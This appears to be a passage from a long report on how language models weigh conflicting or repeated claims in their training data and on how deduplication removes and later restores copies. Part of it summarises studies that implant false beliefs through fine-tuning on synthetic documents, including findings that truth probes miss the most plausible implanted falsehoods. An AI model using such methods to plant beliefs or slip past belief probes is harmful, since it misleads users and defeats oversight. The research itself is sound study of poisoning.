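Texts that disagree usually differ in other ways too, and a model may learn more from some kinds of text than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this by *fine-tuning* a model (training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts). They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. For each person, five short biographies in one style contained the first set, and five in another style contained the second.

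The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, then compared the probabilities it gave to two plain statements, one from each set. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the first style's statement got the higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

| Styles compared | Preference for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
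| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

These preferences are modest and vary by subject. In the comparison of newspapers with novels, the score was 80.1% for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. The model still favoured the newspaper version when the test statements sounded like a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. Three other models, two of them Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. The preference grew with model size.

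Giving more weight to formal writing would usually help a model learn true facts. It would not help with a figure like the 80% for biodiversity, which appears in journal articles and United Nations reports. If someone corrects such a figure only on a blog or a forum, the model may give the correction less weight.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal texts because those texts tend to agree with most others. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and began biographies with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, the two groups contradicted each other, and additional biographies with no named source agreed with one group or the other. For each remaining person, the training data contained only two conflicting biographies, one from each group.

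When the additional biographies split evenly between the two groups, the model showed almost no preference in the unsettled disputes. As the split grew more uneven, up to nine to one, the model increasingly favoured the majority group's claims in those disputes. The same happened when the sources were volumes of the same invented newspaper, numbered below 1,000 in one group and above 1,000 in the other. The preference developed gradually over about ten passes through the training texts.

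The same method could undo the preference for newspapers over novels. Adding equal numbers of supporting texts for each style erased the preference. Adding nine texts that agreed with the novels for every one that agreed with the newspapers reversed it. Since the preference depends on the surrounding texts, it can't be a fixed feature of how models learn.

### How agreement on one claim supports another

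These experiments suggest how a source's well-supported claims can add weight to its other claims. If an encyclopedia agrees with most of the corpus about capitals, dates and chemical elements, training links its style or name with statements that other texts confirm. If the encyclopedia also repeats a doubtful figure, the model may learn that figure more readily than it would from a source that agrees with other texts less often.

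Treating a source as reliable because other texts agree with it is sensible if the agreement is independent. But Li and colleagues' supporting biographies were rewordings of a single invented set of details, so derivative text was enough to make a source seem reliable. A source that repeats popular errors could gain trust in the same way, while a critic who correctly disputes several of them could lose it.

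Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined whether a source's track record changes how much a model learns from its later statements. They replaced famous people's names with random strings and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about those people. Other sentences stated which string stood for which person. Sentences with one meaningless tag always agreed with the answers in the training data, while sentences with another tag never did.

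The researchers then trained the model on new identifications, all of them correct, with no questions to confirm them. The model made more use of those with the tag that had previously been reliable. The difference was small, though it grew with model size. Smaller batches also produced a stronger effect, so it may be weaker in pretraining, which uses large ones. When the researchers asked for names directly, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

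Pretraining could reward this kind of learning because errors tend to occur together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a simplified case. Each training example contained two facts, which were either both correct or both random. A model that notices an error in the first fact can lower its confidence in the usual answer to the second. If a proportion *ρ* of the examples are correct and there are very many possible answers, the largest possible reduction in log loss on the second fact is

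−*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*)

The entropy of whether an example is correct is 0.693 nats when half the examples are correct, but only 0.056 when 99% are. Even at 99%, a small model learned to tell correct examples from incorrect ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and began to make this distinction after about 7,500.

Llama 3, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, behaved consistently with this account. After false sentences about which languages people speak, it assigned the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.6 times lower than after true ones. The evidence that errors cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false occurred together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But an event usually gets this label because the article says it did not happen, which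 does not mean the article is wrong.

In this experiment, "true" means "most frequent in the training data", and the errors were random. The paper acknowledges that real errors follow more specific patterns. If most texts contain the same false figure, a model that learns this way would treat the figure as true. It could then become less confident in whatever follows a correction, because the correction looks like an error.

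### Where competing answers meet

A model that gives the majority answer may still have learned the minority one. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for the point inside a model where the two answers compete. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that differed in only one detail, such as where the person had studied. They continued training four existing models on these biographies, and trained a second copy of each on a version with the contradictions removed.

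A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any one of them. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the clean copy and the copy trained on contradictions became more certain at about the same rate until around layer 40. After that, the clean copy kept becoming more certain, while the copy trained on contradictions became less certain. The other three models also showed conflict only in their last few layers.

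To test whether these layers affected the answer, Pham and colleagues transferred internal activity from the clean copy to the other copy, one layer at a time. They counted how often this switched the answer to the one the clean copy had learned. They repeated the test with questions about real subjects, including some questions whose answers change over time or depend on a point of view.

| Model | Answers switched, invented people | Answers switched, real subjects |
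|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 27.4% |

More precise interventions worked better, but they were still less effective for real subjects than for invented people. Each layer contains *attention heads*, small units that carry information from one part of the text to another. Amplifying the heads that most favoured the desired answer switched 84–99% of answers about invented people and 48–78% of those about real subjects.

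The researchers controlled everything the models had read about the invented people, but the real subjects had already appeared in the pretraining data, which probably included both competing answers in unknown numbers and contexts. With real subjects, fewer of the influential heads supported just one answer. Pham and colleagues write in their summary that such specialised heads are "far more common" in invented conflicts, but the averages differ by a factor of only 1.3 to 2, so the difference in specialisation may explain only part of the gap. Even the real-subject test was partly artificial, because the researchers created its contradictions by inserting false answers into accurate passages.

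Pham and colleagues found no single mechanism that handles all conflicts. Attention heads that were influential in at least half of the cases could switch only 3–29% of answers about real subjects. They suggest that each answer has its own pathway and that the prompt determines which pathway is stronger. Their search was fairly coarse, and they don't rule out a shared mechanism.

*Layer of Truth* also locates the competition in late layers, mostly layers 25 to 36 of a model with 3 billion parameters. Restoring clean activity in those layers recovered up to 56.8% of the correct answers that training on false claims had displaced. Both studies estimated early predictions with the same technique, which is less reliable in early layers, so their agreement on the location is weaker evidence than it appears. The recovered answers are better evidence that a fact can remain in a model that no longer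 outputs it.

### When nearly every document agrees

Many canonical claims, such as the 80% biodiversity figure, face hardly any opposition. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues are closer to this situation because all of their synthetic documents about a claim supported it.

The models usually began to adopt a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. With the amount of training held constant, repeating 2,000 documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 separate ones for the more plausible claims. For one implausible claim, however, using the smaller set reduced the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.

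Slocum and colleagues also varied the quality of the documents, starting with poor ones that were vague, contradicted one another and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents more consistent or more direct increased belief substantially, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Derivative texts about a famous number tend to be both consistent and direct, because their writers copy the number and state it in a sentence.

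Plausible claims were hard to dislodge once a model had adopted them. The researchers told models that recent training had taught them something false and asked them to rely on common sense, but belief fell only slightly. A second model then argued against the claim over four turns of conversation, and most of the plausible claims persisted. Letting a model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. Sutradhar and Roger later trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. Under pressure, that model gave up the listed facts more easily than other models gave up facts learned from 10,000 documents.

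The implanted claims also resembled ordinary knowledge in the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. For most claims, it labelled the implanted falsehood true and the real fact false. A stricter classifier, which searched for any consistent difference, caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

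Blatant falsehoods produced less consistent behaviour. A model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The law contradicted much of the model's other knowledge, because so much of it depends on gravity. Much less depends on a background statistic about irrigation or biodiversity, so such a statistic is probably easier to teach.

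### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments can show that a model is capable of learning in a certain way, but not how often this happens in pretraining. One reason is that documents about a claim are much more concentrated in fine-tuning data. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for each claim, which would be about 0.0003% of a 6-trillion-token corpus like the one for Olmo 3. We therefore can't use the threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents to estimate how many copies of a claim pretraining would need.

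Fine-tuning comes last, so a model has much less opportunity to forget what it learns then than what it learns in pretraining. The fine-tuned models also started with knowledge and preferences from earlier training that the researchers did not control. Li and colleagues could reverse a preference for newspapers but could not observe how it developed, and they acknowledge that they ran no pretraining experiment. Krestnikov trained from scratch, but on small corpora in which about half of the solutions were wrong. A direct test would insert false claims into a full pretraining run, with some copied exactly and others scattered among several wrong answers.

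Some evidence comes from pretraining itself. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of models from two openly documented families, including OLMo 3. They showed the models obvious claims labelled true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned to recognise what sounds true rather than what is true would do badly on these questions.

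During training, the models switched repeatedly between following what was true and following what sounded true, although their scores on standard tests stayed stable. On a related test, which checked whether models did the arithmetic or just continued a number pattern, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced these swings but did not eliminate them.

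Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which prevails. Their test measures how a model responds to a prompt, not how it learned from contradictory texts. Still, their results mean that a model's ability to tell a familiar misconception from a fact can depend on exactly when its developers stop training.

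## How deduplication finds and removes copies

Before training a model, most developers remove repeated text from the corpus, usually keeping one copy. This step, called *deduplication*, reduces how often a claim appears in the training data when the texts that state it are copies of one another. But developers do it mainly because repeated text, whether true or false, wastes computation, leads models to recite their training data, makes private details easier to extract, and distorts test results.

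### Why developers remove duplicates

Much current practice follows *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which examines four English corpora: C4 (360 million web pages), RealNews (31 million news articles), LM1B (30 million sentences of news commentary) and the English part of Wiki-40B (2.9 million Wikipedia pages). Each corpus has a training set and a smaller validation set, which researchers hold back to test the model.

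| Corpus | Training examples with a near-duplicate in the training set | Training tokens in a repeated passage of 50 or more tokens | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| RealNews | 13.6% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| LM1B | 4.9% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The creators of C4 and RealNews had tried to remove duplicates, but one 61-word passage about wedding design still appeared 61,036 times in C4. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 had only two members, but the largest had 250,933. Much of the repeated text in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their cities and dates. In the news corpora, many near-duplicates were the same article on several sites.

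Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, and had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the original corpus, 1.9% of the tokens a model wrote were in a run of at least 50 tokens copied from its training data. For the deduplicated versions, the figure was 0.19% or 0.14%, depending on the method. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms the drop in memorisation with the same models, but points out that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates.

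Memorisation becomes a privacy problem when the repeated text contains private information, such as a phone number. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that the rate at which models reproduce a passage rises faster than its number of copies. Removing copies therefore reduces the risk more than proportionally, but a password that appears only once will still be in the corpus.

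Overlap between training and validation sets makes models look better than they are. Researchers often report *perplexity*, which rises with the average log loss, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues found that an existing model, Transformer-XL, had a perplexity of 10.1 on validation sentences with a near-duplicate in the training set and 23.6 on the rest.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation repeated documents waste by training models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Documents that occurred once supplied 90% of the training tokens, and a smaller pool of repeated documents supplied the other 10%. The damage peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, the peak came when a pool of 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. That model did only as well as one trained without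 repeats on 67% of the computation, so repeats that made up a tenth of the training tokens wasted the equivalent of about a third of the computation. Repeating a larger pool a few times, or a tiny pool thousands of times, generally did less harm. The 67% comes from a curve fitted to six training runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact number.

Deduplication also tends to raise scores on standard tests. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, applied one deduplication procedure to four existing corpora. The average score rose by 0.2 points for C4, where they removed 8% of the text, and by 2.9 points for a web corpus where they removed 61%. The benefit may be smaller for hand-selected corpora. Deduplicating one of these, the Pile, raised the average score by 1.1 points, but Penedo and colleagues note that an earlier project had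 found little effect.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method catches only identical documents. A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software computes this number for each document and discards the document if the number has come up before. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented model with 70 billion parameters, describes this as a first pass that cut 48.83 billion documents to 40.21 billion. The developers stored the numbers in a *Bloom filter*, a record that saves memory but occasionally causes a new document to be discarded as a copy.

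Exact hashing keeps both copies of a text if they differ by even one character, because their hashes are different. Lee and colleagues found two copies of a news story that differed only in their opening, where one had the name of a town and the other had the initials of a news agency.

A second method finds repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. Lee and colleagues joined the corpus into one string and listed every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This list is a *suffix array*. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Entries that start with the same text, such as "ana" and "anana", are next to each other, so the software can find repeats in one pass down the list instead of comparing every pair of documents. Building the list for C4 took less than 12 hours on a single large machine.

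The researchers removed only matches of at least 50 tokens. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common in ordinary writing. They found no false positives when they manually checked 25-token matches, but doubled that length to be safe. At 50 tokens, the method will remove a long quotation or a pasted press release but not a sentence such as "Irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops".

This method cuts out a passage and keeps the rest of the document, so it can also separate a claim from its source. Lee and colleagues point out that many documents repeat the same attribution, so the software might delete only the attribution, and the model would then learn the content without it. They did not investigate how often this happens.

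### MinHash and near-duplicates

To catch near-duplicates, most developers use *MinHash*, a method that estimates how much wording two documents share. The software first lists every run of five consecutive words in each document, known as a 5-gram. The *Jaccard similarity* of documents A and B is the number of different 5-grams that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either:

*s* = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

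Similarity ranges from 0, for documents with no five-word run in common, to 1, for identical documents. Calculating similarity for every pair would be too slow, since the 40.21 billion documents left after K2-V2's first pass form about 8 × 10^20 pairs. MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers that the software can compare much faster.

For each document, the software applies a hash function to every 5-gram and keeps only the smallest result. Each distinct 5-gram across two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the documents' results agree exactly when the 5-gram that produces it occurs in both. The probability that the results agree is therefore *s*, the share of distinct 5-grams that occur in both documents.

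One agreement proves little, so the software repeats this with many hash functions. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, used 112 functions and divided the results into 14 groups of 8, called bands. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 results agree in at least one band. The chance of this follows in four steps:

- All 8 results in a given band agree with probability *s*^8.
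- At least one result in that band differs with probability 1 − *s*^8.
- All 14 bands contain a difference with probability (1 − *s*^8)^14.
- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14.

With *b* bands of *r* hashes, the general formula is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

Putting more hashes in each band makes a match less likely, and using more bands makes it more likely. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes each. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on a model for text about manufacturing, used 20 bands of 20.

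| Similarity | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb2) | 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | 20 bands of 20 (ManufactuBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% | 21% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |

The 450 bands give a sharper cut-off but require 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112. Lee and colleagues also checked each match directly and removed a document only if the similarity was above 0.8 on two measures. FineWeb2 uses the settings of an earlier English corpus, FineWeb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, explains that the developers accepted a less sharp cut-off to save computation.

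### Three versions of one story

Suppose a news agency publishes this invented story:

> Irrigated land produces 40 percent of the world's crops, according to a report released on Monday. Farmers in dry regions depend on irrigation most. The report warns that rivers and aquifers are shrinking, and it urges governments to spend more on repairing old canals and pumps.

One newspaper reprints it word for word. Another changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" and leaves everything else alone. A columnist writes a paraphrase:

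> Two-fifths of everything we grow comes from irrigated fields, according to a new study. Farmers in dry places would struggle without that water. Because groundwater is running low, the researchers want more public money to repair ageing channels.

The original has 46 words, so it has 42 5-grams. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the original and the edited version share 37 of the 47 distinct 5-grams across both. The paraphrase has 32 5-grams, none of which occur in the original.

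| Version | 5-grams shared with the original | Similarity | Chance of a match with 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprint | 42 of 42 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Edited version | 37 of 47 | 0.79 | 89% |
| Paraphrase | 0 of 74 | 0.00 | 0% |

Exact hashing would already have caught the reprint. MinHash would probably also catch the edited version, which the 50-token rule would miss because the longest unchanged run is only 30 words. The paraphrase would stay in the corpus, although it makes the same claim. Of the four texts that gave the 40% figure, two will usually remain.

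Deduplication easily misses edited copies of short texts. If the second newspaper also changed "rivers" to "lakes", the similarity would fall to 0.62 and the chance of a match to 25%. In a 500-word story, the same two changes would leave the similarity at 0.96 and a match almost certain.

The length of the word runs matters as well. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a corpus deduplicated by comparing runs of 13 words, with a similarity threshold of 0.8. Replacing one word can change 13 of these longer runs. The original and the version with "Tuesday" would have a similarity of only 0.45, so deduplication would probably keep both.

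### Grouping by meaning

Some developers compare documents by meaning to catch duplicates that share little wording. *SemDeDup* (Abbas et al., 2023) introduced a widely used method for this. A small language model converts each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar documents close together. The software sorts the embeddings into clusters so that it only has to compare documents within the same cluster. It treats two documents as duplicates if the angle between their embeddings is small enough. NVIDIA, whose data-preparation software includes the method, says the last step is to keep one document from each group of duplicates.

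Abbas and colleagues removed half of a set of captioned images with little loss of performance. They also report that their method improved on earlier approaches when used for language models trained on C4. ManufactuBERT applied MinHash and then SemDeDup to a set of web pages about manufacturing, and together they removed about 80% of the documents.

Removing paraphrases as well as exact copies may become more useful as models become more capable. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that documents with the same meaning have increasingly similar effects on the weights of more capable models. For a large model, a close paraphrase may therefore waste computation much as an exact copy does.

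Comparing embeddings is a much less precise way to find repeated claims. The original version of SemDeDup represented a whole document by a single embedding from a model with 125 million parameters, and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that such models produce relatively poor embeddings. ManufactuBERT's developers used a different model, split each document into chunks and averaged the chunks' embeddings. Either way, the embedding mostly reflects the document's overall subject. A report on dams and a school textbook could both state the 40% figure in one sentence and still have very different embeddings. An article that repeats the figure and another that disputes it could have similar embeddings, and the software might then delete the only objection.

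### One crawl or all of them

Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken snapshots of the web since 2007. A page that stays online can appear in dozens of snapshots, so developers must decide whether to look for duplicates within each snapshot or across all of them.

The FineWeb paper tested both approaches on 96 snapshots. It first worked backwards from the newest snapshot, removing any page that resembled one already kept. This removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. But a model trained on the result scored hardly better than one trained on data with no deduplication.

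To find out why, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. A page from 2013 survived this process only if no later snapshot contained anything similar, which seems to have favoured junk over pages that people kept online.

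Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better scores, so FineWeb's developers chose that approach. As a result, up to 96 copies of a page that never changed could remain in the corpus. If a long-lived page states a canonical claim, a model could therefore train on the same text many times. FineWeb2's developers instead removed duplicates across all snapshots, one language at a time, but recorded how many copies each document had so that they could repeat some documents later.

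Small experiments are a poor guide to deduplication choices. FineWeb's developers simulated an extreme case of 100 identical snapshots. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document still appeared only once, because the sample was too small to include many copies. This may explain why comparisons of methods often find little difference. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) tested four procedures by training models on 20 billion tokens each, and the average scores ranged only from 47.8% to 49.2%. The highest and lowest scores both came from versions of the same Bloom-filter method.

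### Which copy survives

MinHash produces groups of matching documents as well as pairs. In FineWeb, if documents A and B both match document C, all three go into one group, even if A and B don't match each other. The developers then keep one document from each group, and the rules for choosing it vary.

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) and *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), which describes a corpus of mathematical web pages, both favor newer copies.

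| Corpus | Where developers looked for duplicates | Which copy they kept |
|---|---|---|
| C4, as deduplicated by Lee and colleagues | Training and validation sets | The validation copy, if there was one |
| FineWeb | Each snapshot separately | A random one |
| Japanese web corpus | Across crawl dates | The most recently crawled |
| InfiMM-WebMath-40B | Each snapshot, then neighbouring snapshots | The newer one, if the web address was the same |
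| K2-V2 | 99 snapshots and curated sources together | Curated before crawled, and newer before older |

When copies are identical, this choice affects only the date and address attached to the text, but near-duplicates can differ in what they claim. K2-V2's developers found that small groups typically consisted of successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. A corrected article is also a near-duplicate of the original. If the agency in the example replaced "40 percent" with "30 percent", the two versions would have a similarity of 0.83 and a 97% chance of matching, so deduplication would normally keep only one of the two figures.

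A rule that keeps the newest copy would favour the correction, unless another site reprinted the old version later. A random choice favours whichever version has more copies. If ten sites carried the original, one carried the correction, and all eleven copies ended up in the same group, the correction would have a 1 in 11 chance of being kept.

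## What deduplication leaves in and what later steps add back

Deduplication compares wording, but a claim gains apparent support from every text that repeats it, even in different words. Removing copies therefore leaves much of the amplification in place. Developers may also later restore some copies or have language models write new texts based on the texts they kept.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts about one question. Of these, 600 are word-for-word copies of the same report from different websites. The report bases its answer on a single study. Another 380 texts paraphrase the report. The remaining 20, all worded differently, use two other studies to dispute the answer.

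| What we count | For the report's answer | Against it | Ratio | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts before deduplication | 980 | 20 | 49:1 | 98% |
| Texts after deduplication | 381 | 20 | about 19:1 | 95% |
| Underlying studies | 1 | 2 | 1:2 | 33% |

Deduplication removes 599 of the 1,000 texts, but an ideal model would still give the report's answer a probability of 95%. The two sides would have equal numbers of texts only if the software also removed 361 of the paraphrases. But the evidence favours the critics. If the three studies are independent and each has the likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 used earlier, they multiply the odds that the report is right by 3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/3.

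Deduplication can also make the imbalance worse. If 15 of the 20 dissenting texts were reprints of one article, only six would remain, and the ratio of supporting to dissenting texts would rise from 49:1 to about 64:1. Deduplication reduces a claim's share of the texts only if its supporters copied one another's wording more than its critics did.

Comparing documents by meaning can catch some paraphrases, and *CuraWeb* (2026) includes this step in its method for preparing web text. But if the step removed 80% of the texts on each side, the share that *ManufactuBERT* reports for its whole corpus, about 76 supporting texts and four dissenting ones would remain, and the ratio would still be 19:1.

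Deduplicating individual claims would address repetition more directly. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims, reports that MinHash missed paraphrased pairs in the system's training set. A second pass compared embeddings and removed any claim too similar to one already kept. That training set already consisted of separate claims, whereas a web page may contain dozens. Deduplication could also still mistake an objection for a duplicate and delete it.

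### Remembering words and believing claims

Near-duplicates that survive deduplication still help a model memorise the original wording. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured this effect in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them, each with nine altered versions, into a collection of 100 public-domain books. They further pretrained a model on the books, then tested how well its probabilities revealed which passages it had trained on. They then repeated the experiment with exact copies so they could express the effect of each altered version as a fraction of an exact copy's effect.

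| Altered version | Effect compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.60–0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 50% of tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The ranges cover four models, and the single figures come from one of them, GPT-Neo 1.3B. Shared words mattered much more than shared meaning. A version with 15% of its tokens replaced at random had more effect than any of the paraphrases, even though random replacements often turned a passage into nonsense. GPT-4o's paraphrases probably had the largest effect of the three because they kept more of the original wording. On average, they shared 29 four-token sequences with the original, compared with 8 for Llama 3's. Shilov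 and colleagues caution that the balance between wording and meaning might differ in larger models trained from scratch.

One study searched for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus whose developers had already deduplicated it by document. The researchers chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times, and estimated that each had about 4,000 more near-duplicates within 14 token edits. Removing every exact match of 50 tokens would still leave an average of about 2,500 near-duplicates per passage within 20 edits. The passages were chosen for being unusually repetitive, but over 700,000 sequences in the corpus occurred at least 1,000 times. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

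Memorising a string is different from believing a claim. A model has memorised a string if it gives those exact words a high probability. It might do this for the opening of a famous novel without treating the events as real. *Layer of Truth* defines belief as a model's preference between a true and a false completion of the same statement. A model can have that preference without being able to reproduce any particular source.

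If an editor corrects "40 percent" to "30 percent" in a paragraph and changes nothing else, the new version contradicts the old one but shares nearly all of its words. By Shilov and colleagues' measure, the corrected version would help a model memorise the original paragraph almost as much as another exact copy would.

The same measure can be used to estimate roughly how deduplication affects the invented corpus. For memorising the report's exact wording, the 380 paraphrases would have the same effect as 49 to 129 exact copies. This estimate is only illustrative, because Shilov and colleagues used just ten versions of each passage, not hundreds. Removing 599 of the 600 real copies would reduce the combined effect from that of roughly 650–730 exact copies to that of 50–130, a fall of 82–92%. The share of texts that support the report's answer would fall only from 98% to 95%. The large drop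 in copied output that Lee and colleagues measured after deduplication is therefore poor evidence that models also stopped giving popular errors as answers.

### Why developers restore copies

A model may fail to learn a fact that appears only once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every statement in the corpus is correct. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), which tests this relationship experimentally, concludes that deduplication does not always help.

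Copy counts can also indicate which texts are worth training on. Penedo and colleagues found that in FineWeb's 2013 snapshot, pages with later copies made better training text than pages without them. They suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing copies from groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line. These removed 71.5% to 85% of the tokens, and each produced a worse model than deduplicating every snapshot separately.

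For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues used the copy counts they had recorded during deduplication to repeat selected documents, a step they call "rehydration". They first checked what share of documents their quality filters removed at each copy count. In most of the languages they examined, the filters removed the largest shares of documents that occurred only once and documents with very many copies.

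They grouped documents by number of copies and used these removal rates to set each group's weight. Documents in the group with the lowest removal rate appeared ten times in the training data, and those in groups with rates above the overall average appeared once. The other groups got weights in between. For example, if the filters removed 50% of documents overall and 30% from the group with the lowest rate, a group with a 40% removal rate would get a weight of about 5.5. Penedo and colleagues tested the method by training a separate model for each of nine languages on 350 billion tokens. Scores generally improved, even in languages that had gained little from deduplication.

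The filters use features such as punctuation, repeated phrases and the presence of common words. They don't check facts, so a tidy page can get the same weight whether its statistics are true or false.

The developers of *K2-V2* also restored copies, but based the weights directly on how many duplicates a web document had:

| Duplicates found | Times the document appears in training |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
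| 2–5 | 3 |
| 6–100 | 5 |
| 101–1,000 | 8 |
| Over 1,000 | 10 |

They chose these numbers by rule of thumb, guided by small preliminary experiments. The shares they list for web documents that had duplicates, including versions with added questions and answers, add up to about 49% of the whole training mix. The shares for web documents without duplicates add up to about 24%.

Penedo and colleagues object that these weights favour the most copied documents, which they found were lower quality. K2-V2's developers themselves report that groups of 1,000 or more duplicates mostly contain disclaimers, terms and conditions, and similar templates. The disagreement concerns very little text, though, because documents with over 1,000 duplicates make up less than 0.01% of the mix.

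In the invented corpus, with K2-V2's weights, the report would appear eight times in training instead of once, which would barely change the ratio, making it 388:20. The effect would be much larger if each paraphrase appeared on three websites and each dissenting text on only one. Deduplication would then reduce the ratio from 87:1 to 19:1, and the weights would raise it back to 57:1.

K2-V2's developers recommend the number of years a document stays online as a simple signal of quality. This gives claims an advantage over their corrections. A page from 2014 may have appeared in dozens of snapshots, whereas a rebuttal from last year can have appeared in only a few. If both pages stay online unchanged, the older one will get the higher weight for years.

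### How many copies to keep

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison of keeping one copy with keeping several, using repeated passages inside documents. Passages with very high counts were mostly menus, licences, advertisements and other boilerplate. Those with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted material, so the researchers wanted to keep more of them.

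Their rule grew out of a side effect of existing software. Suffix arrays for a whole corpus are expensive, so developers usually split the corpus into parts and look for repeats within each part. In a simplified version of this process, a copy survives only if no other copy lands in the same part. With *C* copies spread at random over *N* parts, each copy is alone with probability (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1). The expected number of survivors is therefore

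*g* = *C*(1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1)

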